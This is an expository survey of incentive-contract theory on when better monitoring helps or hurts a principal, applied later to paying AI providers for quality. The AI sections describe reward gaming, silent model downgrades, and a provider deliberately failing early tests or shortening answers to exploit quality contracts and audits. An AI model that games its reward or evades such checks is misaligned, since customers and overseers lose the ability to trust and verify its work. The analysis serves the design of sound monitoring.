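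Suppose one set of sales data gives the correct signal 70% of the time, whether or not the product will be profitable. Another gives a favourable signal with probability 0.5 if the product will be profitable and 0.2 if it won't. Neither is Blackwell more informative. If the firm were paying a risk-neutral agent to make the product profitable, with a pay floor of zero, the second set would be cheaper, because its favourable signal is 2.5 times as likely when the product is profitable as when it isn't, compared with 2.33 times for the first set. But for paying the consultant, the first set is at least as good, whatever the firm wants the consultant to learn.

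The difference arises because the consultant can't affect whether the product is profitable, so a bonus that depends only on profitability gives it no reason to investigate. The firm has to make a correct report earn the consultant more than an incorrect one, and both signals contribute to that gap. With two possible states and two signals, the data with the larger difference between the signals' likelihood ratios are better. Here the differences are 1.90 and 1.88, or 1.90 and 1.20 if the ratios are inverted. With more states or signals, a higher place in the conic-span order still guarantees a cost at least as low, but is no longer necessary for it.

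### When evidence is plentiful

If the principal can run a monitor many times on the same action, it can rank almost every pair for a risk-averse agent without knowing the agent's utility function. Frick and colleagues show that the cost above first-best shrinks roughly like e⁻ⁿᴰ as the number of runs n grows. In the two-action model, the rate D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s)),

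a measure of how different the results of careless work look from those of careful work. With several cheaper alternatives, the one that is hardest to detect sets the rate.

This formula applies when the outside option is high enough for the principal to hold back pay after bad results. If the floor leaves the agent with a rent, the rate is lower and depends on the Chernoff distance, which measures how far the results of either action are from a midpoint between them. The rates for the six monitors are:

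| Monitor | Rate when the agent earns no rent | Rate when the floor leaves a rent |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse test | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Sharper test | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| Graded failures | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Graded passes | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| P | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Q | 0.83 | 0.22 |

When the agent earns no rent, 100 runs of graded failures are worth about as much as 120 runs of graded passes. The main expense in this case comes from careful agents who fail by bad luck, so strong evidence of carelessness is especially valuable. When the floor leaves the agent a rent, careless agents who pass by good luck also matter, so graded passes ranks higher.

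Frick and colleagues illustrate the value of bad news with two tests whose error probabilities are swapped. The first passes 99% of careful agents and 20% of careless ones, and the second passes 80% and 1%. The first has a rate of 3.2 and the second a rate of 1.5, so the first, whose failures are more reliable evidence of carelessness, is better when the agent earns no rent. The two tests are equally good for someone who only wants to learn from many runs what the agent did.

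Lenient two-level contracts match the best contract's rate because the results of many runs become predictable. If the principal scores the agent by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a careful agent's score will almost always be close to its expected value. The agent therefore faces hardly any risk as long as all scores near that value earn the same pay. A lenient pass mark makes this range of scores as wide as possible by extending it almost down to a careless agent's expected score. If the range went any lower, careless agents would collect the high wage too.

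A more elaborate contract can improve on two-level pay only by changing pay for very unusual scores. Once n is large enough, even a 1% increase in the number of runs saves the principal more than that improvement does. The principal therefore does better with two-level pay and a higher-rate monitor than with the best possible contract and a lower-rate monitor. Linear pay is much less effective because it changes with every small fluctuation in a careful agent's score, so the extra cost falls only in proportion to 1/n.

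A two-level contract can outperform the best linear contract even with modest amounts of data. In one example, each signal averages 1 under careful work and 0 under careless work, with a standard deviation of 1, and the first-best cost is 16.1. With 10 signals, the best linear contract costs about 1.3 more than the first-best, while a two-level contract costs at most 0.6 more. With 20 signals, the extra costs are 0.65 and less than 0.004. With very few signals, linear pay can be better than a lenient two-level contract.

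The exponential rates require a clear gap between the desired action and the next-best alternative. If the agent can reduce its effort by arbitrarily small amounts, the hardest shortcut to detect looks almost exactly like careful work, and the cost approaches first-best more slowly. The agent can also make detection harder by slacking for only part of the job. If it can choose its effort separately in each of ten equal stages, the rate falls to a tenth of what it would be with a single choice, because slacking in one stage affects only a tenth of the signals.

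## When can a better monitor make incentives more expensive?

A principal can reuse its old contract with a better monitor because the agent then faces the same prospects as before. This no longer holds if the new monitor also changes what the agent can do, what the agent believes, or which promises the principal can keep. The principal may then pay more for careful work, or get less of it, despite having better evidence.

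### When the agent sees results before it finishes

Suppose a job has two tasks, each ending with its own coarse test. Careful work on each task takes an effort of 1. The agent is risk-neutral, its outside option is 0 and its pay can't go below zero.

If the results stay hidden until both tasks are done, the principal can pay 4.17 for two passes and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes care on both tasks passes both tests with probability 0.64, so the principal pays 2.67 on average and the agent keeps 0.67 after the cost of its effort. The agent would also get 0.67 by slacking on both tasks, and only 0.33 by slacking on one, so it takes care on both. No contract is cheaper, because two passes are four times as likely when the agent takes care on both tasks as when it slacks on both, which makes the minimum expected payment 2/(1 − 1/4) = 2.67.

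Now suppose the agent sees the first result before it starts the second task. If it fails the first task, it can no longer earn the bonus, so it has no reason to take care on the second. This also weakens its reason to take care on the first task, where care is now worth 0.87 to the agent and carelessness 0.93. The agent is therefore careless on the first task and careful on the second only if it passed the first. The average number of tasks done carefully falls from 2 to 0.4.

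To get careful work on both tasks regardless of the first result, the principal has to offer 2.5 for passing the second task even after a failure on the first. The agent then expects a rent from the second task either way, so the principal has to pay another 2.5 for passing the first. The expected cost is 4.00, the same as for two unrelated jobs.

The principal could also offer no incentive for care on the second task when the first one fails. A bonus of 4.38 for two passes is then enough, and it costs 2.80 on average. But the agent does only 1.8 tasks carefully on average, so the principal still spends more and gets less than it did with hidden results.

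A better test with instant results can therefore cost more than the coarse test with delayed ones. If careless work passed 35% of the time instead of 40%, and the agent saw each result at once, careful work on both tasks would cost 3.56. With the sharper test and instant results, it would cost 2.57, slightly less than with the coarse test and delayed results.

The principal has the same evidence at the end whether or not the agent saw the first result. The agent has four plans to choose from if it doesn't see that result and eight if it does, because its second choice can then depend on the first result. The contract has to deter the extra plans as well.

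The pay floor causes the harm in this example. If the principal could fine the agent without limit, the job would cost 2 with or without feedback. Risk aversion can also cause it, but doesn't always. An agent with square-root utility and an outside option of 2 costs 18 with or without feedback, because the cheapest contract adds the same amount of utility for each pass. With logarithmic utility, feedback raises the cost of getting care every time, because the cheapest contract with hidden results gives the agent less reason to take care on the second task if it passed the first.

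Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002), in *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, study a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot fall below zero and that can choose any level of effort in each of two periods. If the agent doesn't see the first result, the best contract pays only for two successes. If the agent does see it, the principal should also pay for a single success, and add a larger amount for the second. The principal can obtain any given level of expected effort more cheaply by not revealing the first result.

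For a fixed contract, though, they find that feedback often raises effort. When the cost of effort is quadratic and the bonuses are not too large, telling the agent its first result never lowers total expected effort. It also raises the wage bill, since the agent can concentrate its effort where the pay is best. A division manager who is judged on output and doesn't pay the wages would therefore want to give feedback even if the company lost money as a result. This finding doesn't cover the cheapest hidden-results contract, which needs a larger bonus than the finding allows.

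Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found a similar benefit from delay among partners who discipline each other by threatening to stop cooperating. When the partners are patient, reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder to sustain. Delaying the reports lets them reserve punishment for a long run of bad results, much as the principal above reserves its bonus for a full set of good ones.

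The best policy may be to reveal only some results. Hansen (2013), in *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns*, finds that when a worker wants to impress an employer, the employer should reveal middling results but not very good or very bad ones. None of this accounts for the most common reason to give feedback, which is that people who know what went wrong can do the next part better. If that improvement is large enough, showing the results is worth the extra pay.

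### When the agent does not know how good the monitor is

*Informed Principal, Moral Hazard, and the Value of a More Informative Technology* (Chade and Silvers, 2002) studies a principal that knows how informative its monitor is and an agent that doesn't. In some equilibria, a principal with a more informative monitor earns less than one with a less informative monitor.

The two pass-fail tests show how this can happen when the agent has square-root utility and an outside option of 2. If the agent knows which test the principal has, inducing careful work costs the principal 10 with the coarse test and 9.18 with the sharper one. The sharper-test contract pays 9.88 for a pass and 2.94 for a failure. A principal with the coarse test would gain by offering those terms if the agent believed that it faced the sharper test. The agent would work carefully but pass less often than it expected, so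 the principal would pay only 8.49 on average and the agent would end up with less than its outside option.

The agent therefore has good reason to be suspicious of this offer. To convince the agent, a principal with the sharper test has to offer a contract that a principal with the coarse test would not gain by copying. The cheapest such contract pays 11.53 for a pass and 3.87 for a failure. It would cost a principal with the coarse test 10, the same as its own best contract, but it costs the principal with the sharper test 10.77. The better monitor is now more expensive, and the agent gets a utility of 2.25 instead of 2.

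A sharper test can raise the cost of incentives even without risk aversion or a pay floor. If the agent were risk-neutral and fines were unlimited, a principal with the sharper test would have to pay 1.14 to distinguish itself from one with the coarse test, which would still pay 1. The extra cost arises because the agent can't check which test the principal has. If the principal could prove that it had the sharper test, the cost would return to 9.18 in the first case and 1 in the second.

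Silvers also asks whether it helps the principal to learn more about its own monitor. In his example, the principal is initially 55% confident that it has the better of two monitors, then receives a private signal about which one it has. As this signal becomes more accurate, the expected cost of inducing the same action rises from 2774.92 to 2777.02 and then to 2791.95. A principal that is surer of having the worse monitor expects to pay more under its own contract, so it has more to gain from posing as the better type. The better type must then distort its contract further to deter this.

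The increase is only about 0.6%, and the general result holds only under certain conditions. Learning more may also change how often the principal receives each signal, and so how often it ends up with the cheaper contract. Still, the example shows that incentives can cost more even when the monitor itself hasn't become worse.

Signing the contract before the principal receives its signal can remove the problem, because the agent then learns nothing from the offer. Silvers finds that better information helps the principal in this case. For example, a franchiser entering a new market would do well to sign up its franchisee before studying the market.

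### When the principal cannot commit

A threat works only if the agent expects the principal to carry it out. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that cheaper or better information about an agent's performance can make threats less credible and so weaken incentives.

For example, suppose the only incentive is that the principal keeps an agent that passes the coarse test and replaces one that fails. Half of all agents are able, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Able agents pass 90% of the time with care and 50% without it. The others pass 70% of the time with care and 30% without it. These average to the coarse test's usual rates of 80% and 40%. If keeping the job is worth 3 to the agent, care raises its expected payoff by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the effort of 1.

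The principal is willing to carry out this threat because an agent that fails has a 25% chance of being able, while a replacement has a 50% chance. After a pass, the agent's chance of being able is 56%, so the principal prefers to keep it.

If the monitor also reveals the agent's ability, the principal wants to keep an able agent that fails the test, whether the cause was bad luck or carelessness, and to replace a less able agent even if it passes. The test result no longer affects who keeps the job, so it gives agents no reason to take care. The principal now has to pay bonuses for care, which it didn't need to do with the less informative monitor.

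In this example, learning the agent's ability harms the principal only because the principal cannot commit to ignoring that information. The agent's attitude to risk plays no part. Limits on pay matter indirectly, because a principal that can write enforceable bonuses and fines has less need to rely on dismissal.

### When a formal measure undermines an informal bonus

People who work together can often recognise good work that they couldn't prove to a court. A firm can reward such work with an informal bonus, which it pays because it wants to keep the worker's trust. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993) shows that a new verifiable measure can make these bonuses impossible, even if the firm would rather not use the measure.

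In their model, a worker whose firm fails to pay a promised bonus never trusts its informal promises again. The firm therefore pays only if the future profit it would otherwise lose is worth more than the bonus. Without a verifiable measure, a firm that loses the worker's trust also loses the worker and earns nothing from then on. With such a measure, it can fall back on formal bonuses that a court will enforce. The firm then loses less by breaking its word, and the worker knows this, so the firm can credibly promise only a smaller informal bonus.

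The formal bonuses are a poor substitute because the measure doesn't always reflect the worker's real contribution. Sears, for example, used to pay its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics misled customers into buying repairs they didn't need. In the model, the chance of a good score is the worker's effort multiplied by a number that averages 1. The worker sees this number before choosing how hard to work, so they put in too much effort on days when the score responds strongly to effort and too little on other days. The variance of this number describes how distorted the measure is.

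Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with a discount rate of 8% per period, an outside wage of 0.02, a gain of 1 when the work succeeds, and an effort cost of three times the square of effort. The firm's best results with these values are:

| Verifiable measure | Largest credible informal bonus | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| Variance of 3 | 0.72 | 0.058 |
| Variance of 1 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
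| Perfect (variance of 0) | 0 | 0.063 |

Adding the middling measure halves the firm's profit. The poor measure does not reduce profit, because formal bonuses based on it would barely break even and so give the firm little to fall back on if informal bonuses failed. The perfect measure makes informal bonuses unnecessary. If a firm's measure improved gradually from poor to perfect, its profit would therefore fall before it recovered.

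If the measure is so distorted that formal bonuses alone would lose money, improving it helps. The firm would still earn nothing after breaking a promise to pay an informal bonus, but it earns more by keeping the promise, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus. The worker in this model is risk-neutral and the firm can set the base salary as low as it likes, so neither risk aversion nor limited liability explains these results.

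### When the agent works for its reputation

Some agents have no bonus at stake and care mainly about looking competent to a current or future employer. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that such an agent may make worse decisions when the principal can see its decision as well as the outcome.

In his example, an expert chooses between two actions, and the right one depends on which of two equally likely states holds. Half of experts are good and half are bad. A good expert always recognises the first state but can only guess in the second, and a bad expert can only guess in either. If the principal sees only whether the decision was right, the expert does best by following its own judgement, and is right 5/8 of the time.

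If the principal also sees the action, it can work out what the expert believed. An expert who chose the second action when the first state held must be bad, since a good expert never makes that mistake. Choosing the first action never lowers the principal's confidence in the expert, and raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 if the action is right. An expert who believes the second state holds would therefore still choose the first action. Once every expert does this, the decision is right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing from the action about which experts to keep.

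The harm depends on how much the expert's skill differs between the two states. If good experts misread the second state no more than a quarter of the time, they would be willing to choose the second action when their judgement favoured it. Decisions would then be as good as with hidden actions, and the principal would learn more about the expert. Seeing the outcome also helps keep the expert honest, because it exposes one who ignored the evidence. Prat concludes that a principal that can't yet see the consequences of a decision should be especially wary of observing the decision itself.

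He suggests that this may help explain why American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds in a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategy to the companies that hired them, while mutual fund investors mostly looked at returns. The pattern fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Prat's expert doesn't choose how hard to work. When an agent does work hard for the sake of its reputation, better evidence can reduce that effort more directly. As Prat recounts, Holmström showed in 1999 that an agent has less reason to work hard to prove its ability if the principal already knows how able it is. In both cases, better evidence does harm because the principal can't make pay depend on results. Prat's expert is not risk-averse, because it cares only about the average of the principal's beliefs.

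### When the agent reports the results, or rivals can use them

The copying argument assumes that the principal, or a clerk it trusts, can blur the new signal. If the agent holds the evidence and reports it, the agent decides what to blur. *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* (Green, 1982) shows, in a model without payments, that better information can then hurt the principal.

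Suppose there are three equally likely cases. The principal wants to repair a machine in the first two and replace it in the third. The agent strongly prefers a repair in the first case, slightly prefers a replacement in the second, and strongly prefers a replacement in the third. If the agent can tell only whether the third case holds, it reports honestly, because on average it prefers a repair in the first two, and the principal always gets the decision it wants. If the agent can tell all three apart, it gets a replacement in the second case too by claiming that the third case holds. The principal can then get the right decision at most two-thirds of the time. Green shows that this can't happen when the old and the new information each consist of only two possible observations.

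Better monitoring can also lower principals' profits when they compete for an agent. Chang (2020) points out that monitoring makes the agent cheaper to motivate for rivals too, so they can bid more for it. The effect on profits depends on the agent's prudence, which describes how fast its dislike of risk fades as it gets richer. With some competition, monitoring lowers profits if prudence is less than twice the agent's risk aversion, and raises them if it is more. The square-root agent's prudence is three times its risk aversion, so the principals would still gain. For an agent whose risk aversion doesn't change with its wealth, the two are equal, and the principals would lose. They would lose because competition passes the savings to the agent, not because monitoring makes incentives less efficient.

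### When the contract does not adjust

In the 2018 paper by Chaigneau and colleagues, less noise can weaken the agent's incentives but never lowers the principal's profit, so the paper does not always fit well with the others. The agent keeps whatever it produces above a threshold, and less noise discourages it when it needs good luck to reach that threshold.

In one example, output is effort plus noise, the noise is uniformly distributed around zero, and an effort of e costs the agent e²/2. If the noise ranges from −2 to 2, the principal's best threshold is 1.25. The agent then chooses an effort of 0.25, and the principal earns 0.125.

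If the noise shrinks so that it never exceeds 1.25 in either direction, and the threshold stays the same, an agent that makes no effort can no longer reach the threshold by luck. A little effort would barely improve its chances, so it makes none, and the principal's profit falls to zero. If the principal lowers the threshold to 0.65, effort rises to 0.4 and profit to 0.2.

| | Noise up to 2 | Noise up to 1.25, same threshold | Noise up to 1.25, new threshold |
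|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Effort | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Expected pay | 0.125 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Principal's profit | 0.125 | 0 | 0.20 |

A very small reduction in noise would have raised profit slightly even without a new threshold, because expected pay would have fallen by more than the value of the lost effort. Chaigneau and colleagues show that a small reduction always raises profit when the contract starts out optimal. Otherwise, the principal could have raised profit by adding noise to the original contract, so that contract wouldn't have been optimal. Less noise lowers profit only when the reduction is larger and the threshold isn't adjusted.

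In the example, the agent needs luck to reach the threshold because effort is costly and the principal doesn't try to induce much of it. Less noise can reduce effort only because limited liability means the agent loses nothing by falling further below the threshold. Chaigneau and colleagues find the same pattern with a risk-averse agent. They also show why commitment matters. Once the agent has done its work, reducing noise can only lower the agent's expected pay, so the principal will be tempted to do so whatever it announced beforehand. If less noise reduces effort, the principal would want to commit to a noisier measure, and an agent that doubts this commitment will put in less effort from the start.

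### Which of these failures could apply to AI agents

None of these cases contradicts the theorem, because each changes something the theorem holds fixed. In many of them, the principal would avoid the harm if it could credibly discard the extra evidence, for example by hiding the first test result, refusing to look at the expert's decision or ignoring the agent's ability. How serious each problem is for AI therefore depends on what the principal can hide, prove or promise.

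Early feedback is probably the most common problem, because AI agents often run tests as they work. If a company selling an agent's output learns that an early milestone has failed, it may have little reason to keep using its best model on the rest of the job. But hiding test results from a coding agent would prevent it from fixing its mistakes, so a customer could let it see ordinary tests and keep a separate, hidden set for deciding what to pay.

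A company selling AI output may also have a reputation to protect and informal understandings with its customers, so the problems described by Prat and by Baker and colleagues could arise there. If a standard benchmark is good enough to write into a contract but too crude to capture what the customer wants, it might weaken a relationship that had worked on trust.

The commitment problem is different when a model is trained on a reward signal, because the reward influences the model whether or not the developer's promises are credible. A fixed reward scheme is more likely to cause trouble, since a developer may replace the grader without changing the rewards. A model may also learn to game its reward, which is a separate problem.

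Doubts about the monitor and the principal's promises matter most for a model that has been promised payment. The developer knows how good its audits are, while the model may have no information about them beyond what it has been told. The developer can also retrain or shut down the model before paying it, and the model can't sue. Better audits could then make cooperation more expensive unless the developer can also show that the audits are accurate and that it will pay.

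## Does the result hold when a customer pays an AI provider for quality?

A company that sells the output of its AI models fits the textbook model closely. It bears the cost of running them, the customer can't see which one answered a request, and payments can't go below zero because money flows only from customer to provider. If the provider is risk-neutral and the customer pays for quality, a more informative quality test never raises the expected payment. But testing also costs money, and a better test can raise the customer's testing costs by more than it lowers the expected payment.

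### From paying per token to paying for quality

Dütting and colleagues note that providers currently charge by subscription or by the token, a short chunk of text. At a fixed price per token, the provider receives the same payment whichever model it uses, so it gains by using a cheaper one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a healthcare company that buys summaries of medical notes. If the provider sends some notes to a weaker model, the company may attribute the poor summaries to chance.

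They propose paying according to an automatic quality score, with no negative payments, and show that the cheapest such contract works like a statistical test. If there is only one cheaper model, the contract follows the earlier rule of paying only for the signal with the highest likelihood ratio. If there are several and the customer doesn't know their exact costs, the customer should use the test that minimises the highest pass rate among the cheaper models, relative to the good model's pass rate.

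A customer may instead want to minimise the largest payment it could owe. With one cheaper model, the minimum is the provider's saving from using that model, divided by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of results. This distance is 0.7 for the sharper test and 0.4 for the coarse test and both graded monitors. The sharper test therefore cuts the largest payment from 2.50 to 1.43, while grading leaves it at 2.50.

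Saig and colleagues worked out contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models from their published benchmark scores. On two sets of programming problems, getting the provider to use the largest model cost more for the easier set, because the models' pass rates were closer together. In a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, they also considered contracts in which pay never falls as the score rises. The cheapest of these paid only for the top score, and cost $4.19 per million tokens on average and at most $10.60. The contract with the lowest maximum cost $4.73 on average and at most $6.16, with a standard deviation two-thirds lower. A risk-averse provider might well prefer the second contract. If the customer knew only an upper bound on the provider's costs, the cheapest contract cost about 15% more.

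A provider can also save money by using the right model but letting it reason for less time. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly chooses the model and the number of tokens, and receives a fixed share of the value of its output. As the share rises, the provider uses more tokens, and at some threshold it may switch to the better model. A less noisy quality measure saves the customer nothing here if average scores stay the same, as with the straight-line contracts that Holmstrom warned about.

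### When testing costs money

Suppose the coarse test is free, but sorting a result into finer grades costs the customer g. Grading passes cuts the expected payment from 2 to 1.14, a saving of 0.86. If the customer grades every result, its total cost rises whenever g is above 0.86. But failures earn nothing, so the customer only needs to grade the passes. This costs 0.8g on average, so it saves money as long as g is below 1.07.

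In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues study this kind of two-stage evaluation. The customer sees a first signal for free and follows a pre-announced rule for when to pay for a second. The contract sets the provider's payment for each combination of results.

Even perfect evidence may not be worth buying. In one of their examples, the good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while the cheap model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal is uninformative, and the customer can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals which model the provider used. To get the good model, the customer has to spend 1 on the inspection and 1 on the provider, which adds up to the full value of the work.

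Finding the best inspection rule is computationally hard in general, but not when there are few models to choose from. It is also tractable when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In that second case, the cheapest contract needs to pay for only one pair of results, one from each evaluation.

### A study of question answering

Saig and colleagues apply the method to AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts. The provider can use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The free signal is whether an answer has at least 250 characters. The customer can also pay $0.30 to have people compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that people prefer to GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 to the customer.

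| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost per answer | $0.0003 | $0.0003 | $0.0047 |
| Share of answers that are short | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| Short answers that win | 22% | 39% | 46% |
| Long answers that win | 5% | 44% | 55% |
| Average value to the customer | $0.17 | $0.88 | $1.08 |

Under the best contract, the customer inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then uses GPT-4o, and the customer gains $1.00 per answer after all costs, 14% more than with the best contract that always or never inspects. A customer that never inspects settles for GPT-4o Mini and gains about $0.88. Inspecting every answer is the most informative monitor, but it leaves the customer worse off than never inspecting, because the inspection cost of $0.30 reduces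 the $1.08 to at most $0.78, even with GPT-4o.

The payment for long answers deters the provider from using GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model writes short answers about twice as often as the others, so with only the $0.47 bonus it would be the provider's most profitable choice.

The provider gains from inspection too. It receives about $0.05 for an answer that costs $0.005 to produce. Without inspection, the customer asks only for a model that costs almost nothing, and the provider earns little or no rent.

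A provider that could control the length of its answers could easily exploit the contract. If it used GPT-4o Mini and gave only short answers, it would collect about $0.18 per answer if 39% of them still won. Forcing answers to be short might lower that rate, but the rate would have to fall a long way before the strategy became unprofitable. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that providers may manipulate crude measures such as length, and their model assumes that the provider's options are fixed.

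The $2 value is also an assumption. The advantage of selective inspection persisted when inspection was up to five times cheaper or more expensive, and it appeared in about 90% of random resamples of the prompts.

### A study of coding

Their second study uses six OpenAI models and SWE-Bench, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that come with tests. The customer wants GPT-5, which solves 65% of the problems at a reported cost of 140. The most tempting substitute is GPT-5 mini, which solves 59.8% at a cost of 18. The customer checks the provider's work on a few randomly chosen problems and can then check more. When each test costs 125, the best design has 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

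The published success rates and costs give the following totals for three ways of testing:

| | Testing cost | Expected payment | Total cost | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tests | 375 | 553 | 928 | 413 |
| 20 tests every time | 2,500 | 151 | 2,651 | 11 |
| 3 tests, then 17 more if all 3 fail | 466 | 194 | 660 | 53 |

Running all 20 tests every time reduces the payment by almost three-quarters but nearly triples the total cost. The two-stage design is cheapest because GPT-5 fails all three initial tests only 4% of the time, so the customer rarely pays for the other 17.

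In practice, though, this contract would be absurd. It pays only if the provider fails the first 3 tests and passes the other 17, which GPT-5 does about once in 35,000 attempts, so the bonus has to be nearly 50,000 times the cost of using GPT-5. A provider that could tell which problems came first would also fail them on purpose, raising its expected payment from 194 to about 4,500. The study's calculation minimises average cost for a risk-neutral provider and doesn't rule out such a payment.

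In an appendix, Saig and colleagues vary the size of the second set of tests and find that the provider's profit generally falls towards zero as the set grows. The profit jumps when the customer switches from running the extra tests after a perfect first round to running them after a completely failed one. Passing the first round is better evidence that the provider used GPT-5 than failing it, so the switch saves on testing but leaves the provider more rent.

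### Rare inspections and huge bonuses

A customer could also save on testing by inspecting at random. Suppose grading a pass costs 1. The customer could grade only some passes and raise the bonus for a distinguished pass in proportion. A risk-neutral provider's average pay would stay the same, so it would still work carefully.

| Passes graded | Bonus | Expected payment | Grading cost | Total cost |
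|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.86 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 28.57 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,857 | 1.14 | 0.0008 | 1.14 |

The customer can always cut its cost a little more by inspecting less often, so no contract is the cheapest. Saig and colleagues prove that the cost approaches what it would be if inspection were free. The method resembles Mirrlees's rare, severe punishments, but uses rewards instead.

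A cap on payments stops this. If the customer can pay at most 10, it must grade at least 29% of passes, and its total cost is 1.37. Even slight risk aversion also limits the method, because a rarer and larger bonus is riskier. If the provider values a payment of t at t^0.99, the customer minimises its total cost, at 1.22, by grading about 1 pass in 66. Below that rate, the risk premium grows faster than the grading cost falls.

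The paper considers two other restrictions. Under the first, an inspection can only reduce the payment, as when a closer look at code reveals a security flaw. Under the second, the customer can't commit to an inspection rate, so it will inspect at random only if inspecting and not inspecting cost it the same on average. In a numerical example, the customer's cost is 6.6 when it inspects by a fixed rule, 6.375 with random inspection under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second. With neither restriction, the customer can bring its cost as close to 6 as it likes.

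### Choosing how finely to rate the work

Sometimes the customer already has plenty of data and only has to decide how carefully to analyse it. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) studies a firm that sorts an employee's performance data into ratings. A call centre, for example, might use software to rate recorded conversations as "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". Finer ratings cost more. The employee is risk-averse and can't be paid less than zero.

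The firm minimises the sum of expected pay and the cost of producing the ratings. Its best system orders the data by likelihood ratio and divides them into a few bands, paying nothing for the lowest band and more for each higher one. No two bands have the same likelihood ratio, because merging them would save analysis without weakening incentives.

In their simplest example, the agent has square-root utility, and 1 − 1/L is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 under high effort. With an effort cost of 1, the expected payment is 27 with two ratings, 25 with three and 24.5 with four, so adding a third rating is worth at most 2 and adding a fourth at most 0.5. The expected payment cannot fall below 24, however many ratings there are.

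When analysis becomes cheaper, the firm uses ratings that are at least as informative, and average pay falls or stays the same. This agrees with the standard result about payments and also explains why a firm would deliberately keep its ratings coarse. The cost in Li and Yang's model depends only on how often each rating occurs. They warn that this may poorly describe the cost of gathering new evidence, which is what the customer buys in the AlpacaEval and SWE-Bench studies.

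### When the customer can leave at any time

Customers can often cancel an AI service at any time, and their timing may depend on the results so far. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that contracts that work for a fixed period can fail under these conditions.

Suppose a customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses, though a weaker model may take longer to succeed. If the better model raises the cost by a larger factor than it raises the success rate, the provider prefers the weaker one, and a larger payment doesn't change that. On a leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much.

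For a fixed period, the cheapest contract is often one that pays only for an unbroken run of successes. This contract fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and so uses the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that works whatever rule the customer uses to decide when to leave. Under the contract that minimises the largest possible payment, the customer pays a fixed sum if, when it leaves, the results are at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. The sum is the extra cost of the better model divided by the total variation distance, for the exit rule that makes this ratio largest.

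More evidence can make this contract more expensive because the customer can use the evidence to decide when to leave. Suppose a service lasts one or two months, and the better model costs the provider an extra 1 per month. The first month's test passes the better model 55% of the time and the cheaper one 45%. The second month's test is equally likely to identify the model for certain or to be useless. If nobody learns which kind of test it is until the second month, the payment has to be 10. If the first month's report also reveals this, the customer could stay only when the second test is useless. The provider would then bear the cost of a second month half the time with no better chance of proving its quality, so the payment has to rise to 15. The fuller report would not raise the payment if the customer could commit to leaving on a fixed date.

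To decide whether to pay in this way, the customer must know how often each model succeeds. The paper also describes an audit that works without this information. The provider promises an average quality level, and the auditor keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after results below that level and falls after results above it. If the customer withholds payment only when the score exceeds 20, a provider that keeps its promise has at most a 5% chance of going unpaid, no matter when the customer leaves. The customer still needs the success rates and costs to set the size of the payment.

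The paper tests these contracts on success rates and costs from the coding leaderboard. The payment had to be larger to protect an honest provider more strongly from bad luck or to allow a longer service. A contract designed to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard. However, such a contract can fail to deter a model that is both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

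### What real providers do

All these studies calculate or simulate how a profit-maximising provider would respond. Their success rates come from real models, but the researchers didn't offer the contracts to real companies. In Sreenivas and Larson's experiments, learning algorithms play the customer and the provider, and they settle close to the contract and choices the theory predicts.

*AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models produced different patterns of output from the model they advertised. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes silent downgrades and model switches at gateways, which pass customers' requests on to models from several companies. These could result from deliberate misrepresentation, cost control or a configuration mistake.

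Honest providers also change a model's output by adding their own instructions or adjusting how it picks words. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore argues that an audit should compare a service with the full range of legitimate settings and look for individual answers that would be unusual under any of them. *AgentProv* instead examines which software tools a model selects, because providers' hidden instructions can cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers.

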